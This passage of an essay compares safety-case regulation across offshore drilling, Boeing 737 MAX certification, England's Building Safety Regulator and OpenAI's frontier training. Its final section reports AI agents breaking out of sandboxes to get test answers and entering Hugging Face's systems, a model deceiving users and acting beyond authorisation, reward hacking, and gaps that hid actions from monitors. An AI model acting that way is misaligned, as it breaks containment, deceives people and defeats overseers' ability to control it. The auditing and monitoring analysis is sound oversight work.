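Deaths count for very little in such a calculation. At the British value of $2.4 million per life that Hopkins quotes, the eleven deaths on Deepwater Horizon come to $26 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of the spill. He suggests relying on the presidential order behind the test, which lets agencies consider values that they cannot quantify, such as fairness and human dignity. On such grounds, he argues that polluters should pay to prevent accidents whose full cost nobody can repay, and that a hundred deaths in one disaster harm a community far more than a hundred separate deaths. He also argues that governments protect people from crime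 without first calculating whether it is worthwhile, and that BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over Macondo.

These are good reasons to spend heavily on preventing disasters, but they do not show that safety cases are the best way to prevent them. Hopkins's argument about polluters depends on the premise that safety cases are the best form of regulation, which Steinzor denied. Someone who shares all his values could still choose her combination of mandatory technology and criminal liability.

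In 2026, sixteen years after the blowout, a company can still drill in American waters without getting a regulator to accept a safety case. It must get permits, follow prescriptive rules, and keep a safety management system that outside auditors examine at its expense.

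## The Boeing 737 MAX and checking done by the company's own staff

An American aircraft maker cannot deliver an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The evidence includes system safety assessments, which partly resemble a safety case. For each system, such as the flight controls, the maker's engineers list the ways it could fail, grade each failure by its effects, and show that the worse failures are less likely. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the probability limit for a failure they graded "hazardous" was one in ten million.

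Two MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) shows how far Boeing's assessments differed from a safety case. A safety case covers the whole installation. Boeing showed that each change met particular rules, and it did not have to give the FAA its safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The certification rules also contain no general duty like ALARP to keep reducing risk. The team's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned that compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

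Another difference is that HSE's own staff assessed the offshore safety cases, while Boeing employees approved much of the evidence for the MAX on the FAA's behalf.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private individuals. A 2005 rule lets it authorise a unit inside a company to do this work, under what is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Engineers in Boeing's unit examine their colleagues' tests and calculations and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. These engineers are Boeing employees, unlike the outside assessors whom some AI companies have agreed to admit.

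A large project is divided into certification plans, and the FAA chooses which ones to keep. In slides on delegation, the FAA (2023) noted that a company's unit has full authority over everything except inherently governmental functions unless the FAA documents a limit. The FAA therefore has to act to keep any other work for itself.

Delegation makes sense partly because the people who know most about a new flight-control computer usually work for the company that designed it. The 2005 rule was also meant to free the FAA to concentrate on the most safety-critical matters, and there is a lot of other work. Draft slides from the FAA (2023) give Boeing's forecast that its certification submissions would grow by 15% a year, which would double them in five years. Delegation also saves the FAA money. Employing 1,500 engineers to do this work, at an assumed $200,000 each, would cost it $300 million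 a year for Boeing alone.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers, some possibly new to the work. If those 24 had each spent 200 days a year only on oversight, they would have had about three days a year for each Boeing employee in the unit. They also had to judge the plans that the FAA had kept, and only two technical staff were assigned to each Boeing aircraft programme.

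### How MCAS went through certification

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and without correction it might not have met the rules on handling in tight, high-speed turns. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It did not compare readings from two sensors, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

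Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early, but in little detail. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) reports that a May 2012 briefing had 482 slides, with two lines of text about MCAS. A year later, according to a Seattle Times report in The Columbian, Boeing officials decided at an internal meeting to describe MCAS as a modification of an existing system, to avoid a requirement for more pilot training that would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. The minutes of that meeting are strong evidence that Boeing deliberately limited what it said about MCAS.

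The first safety assessment covered a version of MCAS that worked only at high speed, much like one on a military tanker. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down.

By then the safety assessment was out of date. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, although Revision D added the low-speed function and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the assessment did not need updating. Boeing also left the low-speed function out of the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment. An assessor who compared the revision numbers would have found the gap without knowing anything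 about aerodynamics.

Some people at the FAA did know about the change. In a timeline of the certification, DOT OIG (2020), the Transportation Department's inspector general, recorded what different offices had been told. The Seattle Times and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describe the result:

| At the FAA | Knew that MCAS had become more powerful? | Role |
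|---|---|---|
| Flight-test pilots | Yes | Flew the aircraft in the last months of certification |
| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | No | Recommended handing approval of the system to Boeing |
| Official responsible for pilot training | No | Agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual |

Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all 91 by March 2017, when it certified the aircraft. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* says the plans delegated by 2016 included those covering MCAS. The FAA had originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, so it gave up its own check on the system at about the time the system became more dangerous.

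### Four seconds to react

If MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake, Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and correct it. In offshore terms, the crew was the control, and its performance standard was to respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

After making MCAS more powerful, Boeing revised its hazard assessment. It concluded that taking more than ten seconds to react would be catastrophic because the pilot could no longer regain control. Boeing kept its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds and, according to The Columbian, did not submit the revised assessment to the FAA. Safety therefore depended on every crew reacting within ten seconds, but nobody had tested whether ordinary airline crews could.

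The four seconds came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, which usually allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three seconds back to a 1968 document on autopilots and found no studies to support either figure. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events they expected. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming, while on an ordinary flight a faulty sensor could set off several alarms at once and distract the crew from the moving stabiliser.

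Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time. On both fatal flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews did not manage to do this.

Challenging a second assumption also required a specialist. To meet the one-in-ten-million limit, Boeing multiplied the chance of a failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it is designed for). The chance of the failure itself could then be as high as one in ten thousand. The international team thought the FAA had provided the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

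### What the FAA lacked

Missing information was the most harmful problem. FAA engineers lacked the revised hazard assessment and any single document that clearly described MCAS. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* says that Boeing's formal risk assessment reached the FAA only a few months before certification, and that FAA managers did not consider this unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. But the FAA was partly to blame for what it didn't know. Its test pilots did not pass on what they knew, and it could have refused documents that split the description of one system across several files.

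The weak assumption that pilots would react in four seconds went unchallenged because the FAA lacked expertise. The assumption was in the FAA's own published guidance, so Boeing could not have hidden it. The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and nobody designed a test of how crews would cope with MCAS. More documents from Boeing would have helped little if no one at the FAA knew enough about pilots to question the assumption.

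Sources agree less about pressure on the delegated staff. In 2015, many Boeing engineers told the inspector general that managers put undue pressure on them. Insurance Journal (2020) notes that none of the problems he found related directly to the MAX, but the international team reported signs of such pressure on the MAX programme itself. The team also found that engineers had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing's unit before going to the FAA. They could ask the FAA technical questions about an approved method of showing compliance, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. All this would have discouraged anyone at Boeing who spotted the flaw in MCAS from reporting it, though it does not prove that anyone spotted it and kept quiet.

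The problem extended beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee heard from an engineer who had to prepare General Electric's engines for tests and then conduct those tests for the FAA. Britain's offshore rules forbid verifiers from examining their own work.

The FAA had the legal power to keep the MCAS documents, reject them or withhold the certificate, but it did not know it needed to use that power. Its mandate also had some gaps. The rule for changed products let Boeing limit its analysis to the parts it had changed and those affected by the change. Boeing had not changed the angle sensor, so the process did not require anyone to reconsider what would happen if it failed. Boeing could also change many procedures in the crew manual without FAA approval.

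The FAA was slow to act even when it knew more. After the first crash, it ordered new instructions for pilots, which again relied on the crew to stop MCAS. It began its own detailed analysis of the system in January 2019 and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

Another example is a warning light meant to tell pilots that the two angle sensors disagreed. DeFazio and Larsen, the House Democrats who led the main congressional investigation, described it in a letter to the inspector general. Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, but kept building them and concealed the fault for more than a year. An inspector who tested the alert on two aircraft chosen at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. DeFazio and Larsen complained that the FAA refused to act against Boeing even after it learned of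 the fault.

In its final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan. However, the inspector general and the international team reached much the same conclusion about the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS.

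### The case for delegation

Before 2018, the American system had an excellent record. Hart's letter cites only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years, and a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Ladkin had this record in mind when he asked why biased approvals had not crippled civil aviation. But pilots, airlines, mechanics and air traffic controllers contributed to the record, as well as the engineers who approve designs. It is also weak evidence of how well the system handles new software on an old aircraft, just as the Nimrod's thirty years of service were weak evidence about the safety of refuelling it in the air.

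The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that most aviation authorities use delegation, and that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The history of MCAS partly supports this view. The FAA at first kept the review of the safety documents for itself, but the documents its engineer read described a weaker system than the one Boeing was building. If he had also kept the approval, he might have granted it on the same evidence.

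Still, delegation is supposed to give decisions to people with better access to the facts. Boeing's unit could obtain the later documents far more easily than the FAA could, yet the system passed. A regulator needs a way to find out when its delegates are wrong. In February 2021, DOT OIG reported that the FAA had no risk-based method for deciding which of the unit's work to examine, and that the unit's structure did not give its members enough independence.

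### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. According to the Senate's summary, quoted in World of Aviation, the act requires manufacturers to disclose technological changes and gives whistleblowers new protection. The act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a company's unit. Before delegating findings on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave. This requirement would have covered the four-second assumption.

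The FAA had already taken back some work from Boeing in November 2020, when it recertified the MAX and made the compliance findings on the design changes itself, according to HSToday. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that, during the recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Complaints about pressure continued after the law passed. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing paid about $1.2 million in 2021 to settle two FAA cases involving alleged interference with unit members. In August of that year, an FAA manager wrote that Boeing's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021). One employee quoted in CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture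 at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern* had to explain to a manager why they could not approve something, and indicated that the company then looked for somebody else who would. The FAA manager's letter drew on a survey in which 35% voiced such concerns, but American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight* reports that the FAA had asked only 32 of about 1,400 people, so the 35% represents about eleven employees. The sample is too small to measure how common the pressure was, but a bad design can get through if managers can bypass even one engineer.

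Boeing later changed who managed the unit's members. According to The Air Current, an expert panel required by the 2020 law thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but the panel also heard from employees who doubted that Boeing's safety programme would last. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

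### The door plug and what the FAA has returned

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory for a repair and left no record of doing so.

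MCAS was a flaw in an approved design, whereas the aircraft with the missing bolts did not match its design. A better safety assessment would not have caught the missing bolts, but an inspector on the factory floor might have. The FAA stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to its factories. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems ineffective.

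The FAA had also taken back the final check on each finished aircraft, which ends in an airworthiness certificate. It stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of the job, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. A month later it raised the MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month. Alternating weeks lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own. If its inspectors find many more faults than Boeing's staff do, it has reason to doubt Boeing's checks.

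Boeing kept its broader authority throughout. In 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years, so Boeing employees are still making findings on the FAA's behalf in 2026.

The FAA had planned to act on all fourteen of the Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 recommendations by the end of 2025. In June 2026, the inspector general's office still listed two as open. One is to update the rule for changed products, under which Boeing connected new software to an old sensor without fully reassessing the two together.

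## England's Building Safety Regulator and the shortage of assessors

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that the system for checking construction work was too complex and fragmented, and that builders could often choose who checked their work. The chair of the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee recalled, in a debate printed in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), that this gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient. Judith Hackitt's review of the building regulations recommended a stricter regime for high-rises, and Parliament created one in the Building Safety Act 2022. The new Building Safety Regulator was part of HSE, which had assessed offshore safety cases since the 1990s.

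The regulator assesses safety cases for occupied high-rises. It also approves designs for new high-rises and for work on existing ones, through a separate process with its own deadlines.

### Safety cases for occupied buildings

The safety case rules cover residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Preparing a building assessment certificate application* (2025). The regulator told the Lords committee in September 2025 that 13,075 buildings were registered. Each building has a "principal accountable person", such as a landlord or a residents' management company, who must prepare a safety case report.

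The safety case report has to show that the people responsible have taken "all reasonable steps" to stop fire spreading and the structure failing, and to limit the harm if either happens. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings* lists what assessors look for. The report should describe how each kind of accident could happen, how likely it is and what would follow. It should also cover the controls, how they are maintained, and the limits beyond which they no longer work well enough, which are in effect performance standards. It should explain the emergency plan, including whether residents should leave or stay in their flats.

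The principal accountable person applies for a building assessment certificate only when the regulator tells them to, and then has 28 days to do so. A regulatory lead, a fire safety specialist and a structural assessor read the report at their desks. They can visit the building about a specific problem but do not routinely do so. The assessment usually takes at least six months. If they are not satisfied, the regulator must refuse the certificate and give reasons. Residents can often stay in a building that has been refused a certificate while the owner takes interim precautions, whereas an offshore operator without an accepted safety case has to stop work.

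Most early applicants failed. The figures below come from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*, the regulator's evidence to the Lords, a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2025), and the blog of the vendor Brocade, which relays the regulator's reply to a freedom of information request.

| Date | Safety cases decided so far | Refused | Refusal rate |
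|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2025 | 170 | 125 | 74% |
| 29 August 2025 | 346 | 268 | 77% |
| 1 December 2025 | 614 | 448 | 73% |
| 19 May 2026 | 1,012 | 658 | 65% |

Some applicants had not properly assessed the risks, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. Nobody outside the regulator can tell how common each fault was. Brocade reports that the regulator said it did not hold data on the reasons for refusals, although it must give each refused applicant its reasons. Without that data, the regulator will find it hard to tell future applicants what usually goes wrong.

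The regulator aims to assess every existing building within five years, which would take about 2,600 decisions a year. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it made 398 decisions, or about 860 a year. At that rate the remaining buildings would take 14 years. The regulator began with the tallest and riskiest buildings, however, and smaller ones may take less time to assess.

Applicants pay by the hour for this work, so it is limited by more than the Treasury's budget. By December 2025 the average decision cost £23,084, which would come to about £300 million for all the registered buildings. But the same kinds of specialist also work on construction approvals. The Building Safety Regulator said in *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) that its other functions, including certification, affected its capacity and that it gave priority to new buildings. Residents of unassessed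 towers may therefore wait longer because specialists are working on approvals for new ones.

### Approvals for construction work

The construction process has three "gateways". At gateway 1, the regulator advises the local council on fire safety before the council decides on planning permission. At gateway 2, it checks whether the detailed design complies with the building regulations, and nobody may start work until it approves the design. Under the old system, builders could start without waiting for approval. At gateway 3, the regulator checks the completed work, and nobody may move into a new building until it has passed.

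The law allows 12 weeks for a gateway 2 decision on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows how far it was from those deadlines in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

| Type of work | Deadline | Median wait | Cases in progress | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rises and conversions | 12 weeks for new buildings | 20 weeks | 183 | 95% |
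| Repairs to dangerous outer walls | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 292 | 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 1,116 | 91% |

The backlog of internal work is large because the law requires the regulator to approve many small jobs. Leaseholders complained to the Lords committee that even domestic renovations needed its approval, which took up the time of specialists needed elsewhere. The regulator receives about 39 applications for internal work a week. If each took the eight weeks that the deadline allows, about 312 would be in progress at any time (39 × 8). The actual backlog is more than three times that, and it grew over the summer from 952 cases at the end of June.

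Gateway 3 decisions were also late. The legal limit is eight weeks, but *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that 55 of the 158 applications made in 2025 took more than three months. The longest took 550 days, and the delays left 5,594 finished homes empty.

Delay can also leave people in danger or out of their homes. Inside Housing's *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval* describes Skyline Chambers, whose residents had to leave because of serious fire safety defects. Two years later, repairs had not begun. The owner had waited for the regulator's permission, partly because it was hard to find professionals to assess the application. One resident was still paying a mortgage on a flat he could not legally enter.

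### Assessors borrowed from other employers

For each gateway 2 application, the regulator assembled a team of a building inspector from a local authority or private firm, a fire safety inspector or engineer from a fire service, and usually a structural engineer. Many of the building inspectors had probably checked high-rises under the old system, but the regulator now chose them, no longer the builder.

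Bringing a team together took five or six weeks on average, which left two or three weeks for the assessment when the deadline was eight weeks. The regulator had expected outside assessors to do more than three quarters of the work, but its own staff did most of it. It had also underestimated how many applications it would get for work on existing buildings and how long each would take.

In 2024 one private checking firm collapsed and another failed to register under the new rules. As a result, the regulator unexpectedly became responsible for 50 partly or nearly finished high-rises and could not get access to years of their construction records.

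Hopkins and Wilkinson propose paying inspectors enough to compete with industry. The Building Safety Regulator told the Lords that higher pay might attract specialists but would take them from the councils and fire services that also need them. Since this would not increase the national supply, the regulator asked for a long-term plan to train more people.

Higher standards may have made the shortage worse at first. Since April 2024, building inspectors in England have had to register and prove their competence through an assessment. About 3,000 took one, and roughly 70% of them reached the level they had expected. Industry leaders believed that many others had left the profession or planned to because they did not want to be regulated. A government that requires reviewers to prove their competence may therefore have fewer of them for several years.

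In June 2026, the Building Safety Regulator had plenty of people to manage cases, but it still relied on outsiders for technical expertise, including nearly all its engineers. Its figures (Building Safety Regulator, 2026) show that the 152 of its own staff who worked on applications were all case officers, regulatory leads or their managers. The 493 outsiders included 222 building inspectors, 125 structural engineers and 108 fire service professionals. Only 64 of the outsiders worked as part of the regulator's own teams, and many of those 64 were part-time.

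### Too few assessors or poor applications?

The regulator also blamed the applicants. In *'Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us'*, Apps interviewed the regulator's deputy director, Tim Galloway, about the early results at gateway 2. The regulator had approved 31% of applications, while 44% were invalid because they lacked required information, and the rest were rejected or withdrawn. Some applications did not show that the foundations could support the building. In others, the applicant's own analysis showed that the smoke control system would put smoke into the escape routes, which applicants should not need extra guidance to avoid.

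Applicants replied that they did not know what the regulator wanted. The G15, a group of large London housing associations, complained in its *IRC Lords Committee Inquiry into the Building Safety Regulator* that similar applications received different treatment. The regulator admitted that it published guidance on the application process much later than it wanted to, because the regulations were about a year late. The committee's chair thought it unreasonable to expect people to meet a standard without knowing how the regulator would assess it.

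Objection rates at Gateway 1 suggest that clearer criteria help. The regulator objected to 57% of planning applications in 2022, often because a tall building had a single staircase that also connected to areas with a high fire risk. After official guidance called for at least two staircases, the objection rate fell to 17% in 2024. Designers had also learned from two years of objections, so the guidance does not explain the whole drop.

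Poor applications and unclear criteria explain most of the refusals, but a shortage of assessors better explains the delays. For new buildings between April and June 2026, the median time was six weeks for a rejection and 22 weeks for an approval.

The approval rate for internal refurbishment rose from 73% in that quarter to 91% in the 12 weeks to 1 November, but the median wait went from 28 weeks to 30. The wait should have fallen if bad applications were the main cause of delay. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures included NHS buildings and either period may include old cases. Application quality does affect speed, since the regulator says that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster. But the wait for a new high-rise is still 20 weeks, even though nearly every application that reaches a decision is approved.

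### What the government changed

In August 2025 the regulator opened an Innovation Unit with dedicated inspectors and engineers, so that applications for new buildings no longer had to wait for a team to form. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the unit's median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 within a year. The unit also talked to applicants more, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the dedicated staff.

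The regulator also began sending batches of applications to private engineering firms, while overseeing their work. Decisions took a median of 12 to 14 weeks after a case went to a firm, according to the May 2026 edition of the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). In this form of delegation the regulator picks the firm, but it still needs to know whether that firm also works for the developers whose designs the firm checks.

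The government paid for more than a hundred extra employees and later provided £70 million to address the shortage of building safety staff. It also consulted on simpler approval for small jobs, such as replacing fire doors. In October 2025 the regulator forecast that it would decide 77 of its 91 oldest new-build cases by the end of November, but Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* reports that it decided 29.

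The minister, Samantha Dixon, told MPs that the regulator left HSE on 27 January 2026 and became an arm's-length body of the housing ministry (Westminster Brief, *Building Safety Regulator*). The government argued that the move would strengthen accountability and give building safety dedicated leadership (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions)*, 2025). The move was also a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. MPs considered the regulations for 12 minutes, the day before the Lords committee published a report with a chapter on the subject.

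The move added no fire engineers, and it may have weakened the regulator's independence. The regulator now answers to the housing ministry, and the government wants 1.5 million new homes in this parliament. Britain's energy department and America's MMS had a similar conflict of interest over oil. The pressure is out of proportion to the number of homes involved, since the new high-rises awaiting a decision in August 2025 contained about 37,000 homes, or 2.5% of the target.

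### Has the regulator become too lenient?

An overloaded regulator can make applicants wait, or it can shorten the queue by approving applications it has not properly checked. Ministers and developers notice delays immediately, but they may not discover a bad approval until there is a fire. Pressure to speed up therefore gives the regulator a reason to check applications less thoroughly.

The Innovation Unit's approval rate rose from 39% to 91% in a year, which could mean better applications, more help for applicants or a lower standard. Many approvals in late 2025 were "approvals with requirements", according to the November edition of the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025). These let builders start work while they settle the remaining details, which the regulator says are not critical. This is a sensible way to avoid delaying a tower, provided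 that the details are in fact minor and somebody checks them later.

The headline rates also leave out invalid and withdrawn applications. Between April and June 2026 the regulator approved about 173 internal refurbishments and rejected 64, but another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. Including them lowers the approval rate from 73% to 32%. For the three main types of work together, the rate with these included was about 40%, compared with the 31% Galloway gave for early applications. The mix of work may have changed, but on this measure approvals have become only a little more common. The regulator was still turning away many applications in mid-2026, so it was not simply approving everything to clear the backlog.

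It is harder to tell whether the regulator checks the remaining applications as carefully as before. To find out, it could have a second team review a random sample of approved designs without knowing the first team's decision, and publish how often the two disagree. Charlie Pugsley, its acting chief executive, promised in Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications* that faster decisions would never compromise safety. By 1 November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached its final assessment at gateway 3.

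## OpenAI's safety cases for training and what an auditor could check

OpenAI trains its most advanced ("frontier") models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many tasks the model acts as an agent, running programs and using other tools over many steps. OpenAI keeps these agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to separate them from the internet and the company's other systems.

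In July 2026, agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* (Outlook Business) reports that they used a previously unknown bug to get out while trying to obtain the test's answers, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, another model reached the live internet during training through a misconfigured address-lookup service, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

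On 28 September, three days before that training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that a safety case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

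OpenAI described real safety cases as an aspiration, but within six weeks it had made safety cases compulsory for some work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that staff must link every research job involving agents to an approved safety case. An auditor would want to read a few of the approved ones to check whether they are real safety cases, since a team that needs approval before it can start work may write whatever gets approved.

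### Alignment training, containment and monitoring

OpenAI sorts the controls into three groups. One of these, alignment training, should make the model less likely to misbehave. One target is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, much as the July agents went looking for the answers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, people and AI agents review the training tasks, and graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored partly on its reasoning might learn to leave its intentions out. OpenAI would also track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and block a run if that rate exceeds a set threshold.

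Containment covers the sandboxes and the research systems around them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its November account of the whole process, that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It says it also puts each sandbox inside a further layer of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Monitoring checks for misbehaviour during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* lists the automated stages. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to call a person. The monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing that OpenAI monitors.

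On a bowtie diagram with "an agent escapes its sandbox" in the middle, alignment training and containment would go on the left and monitoring on the right. In September, training and containment failed, but the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes. This arrangement depends on the controls failing independently. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the July agents exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, so an auditor should ask which controls still share a server, a password or a team.

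### Who can say no

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review. After the training team finishes its case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

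The dissent report is a sensible response to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. It would work better if the dissenter listed the dangers before reading the safety case.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, though, and the company has said that its stricter security has caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI also accepts its own safety case, whereas a British offshore operator cannot start production until HSE accepts its case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In November OpenAI wrote that the advisory group and the board committee "may" review and oversee its judgements about whether the protections are sufficient, which leaves open who chooses the judgements they see.

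OpenAI showed that it can stop a product when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. But Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi that chief executive Sam Altman presented the cancellation as a normal business decision about a model users would not have liked. I would learn more about the vetoes if one of the three leaders stopped a training run that the company badly wanted.

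### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can turn the controls into questions with checkable answers. These three need different people and different kinds of access.

| Question | Evidence | Access | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does monitoring cover every use named in the case? | Full list of model jobs; the monitor's records; separate records of computing use | Raw logs rather than summaries; the staff who run the systems | Data engineering; knowledge of how research jobs run |
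| Can anyone alter the records? | Storage settings; list of people and programs with power to write or delete | The archive itself; permission to attack a dummy record | Computer security; digital forensics |
| Does an alert stop a run in the stated time? | Time-stamped logs from the violation to the last output; results of drills | Permission to plant a harmless violation in a live run | Reliability engineering; human factors |

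**Coverage.** OpenAI has defined the scope of its monitoring in several ways. In August, its response times applied to RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as the model Sol, and to all tool use by the stronger Astra. In November, it said it monitored "most" internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools. The auditor has to find out what counts as a tool, who decides whether a model is as capable as Sol, and which deployment settings OpenAI does not monitor.

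Since November, a system called Control Room has given each research job an identity number, which the software that runs the model checks before producing any output. The auditor can check that every number also appears in the monitor's records. A program could compare every job in an afternoon, so she wouldn't have to sample them as offshore inspectors have to sample valves. An unregistered job would be in neither set of records, so she also needs a record of computing use from a separate system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI constantly looks for models running outside Control Room.

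A match shows only that the monitor received the job, not that it saw every action. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside evaluators found a flaw last summer that could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor.

OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which accepts new files but does not let anyone change old ones. This protects the evidence from an agent that tries to hide its actions and from an employee's mistakes. To test the storage, the auditor can save a dummy transcript and ask the administrator with the most powerful account to delete it. She should also compare the number of actions in a few transcripts with the number in the logs of the software that ran the model, because write-once storage does not ensure that transcripts were complete when they were saved.

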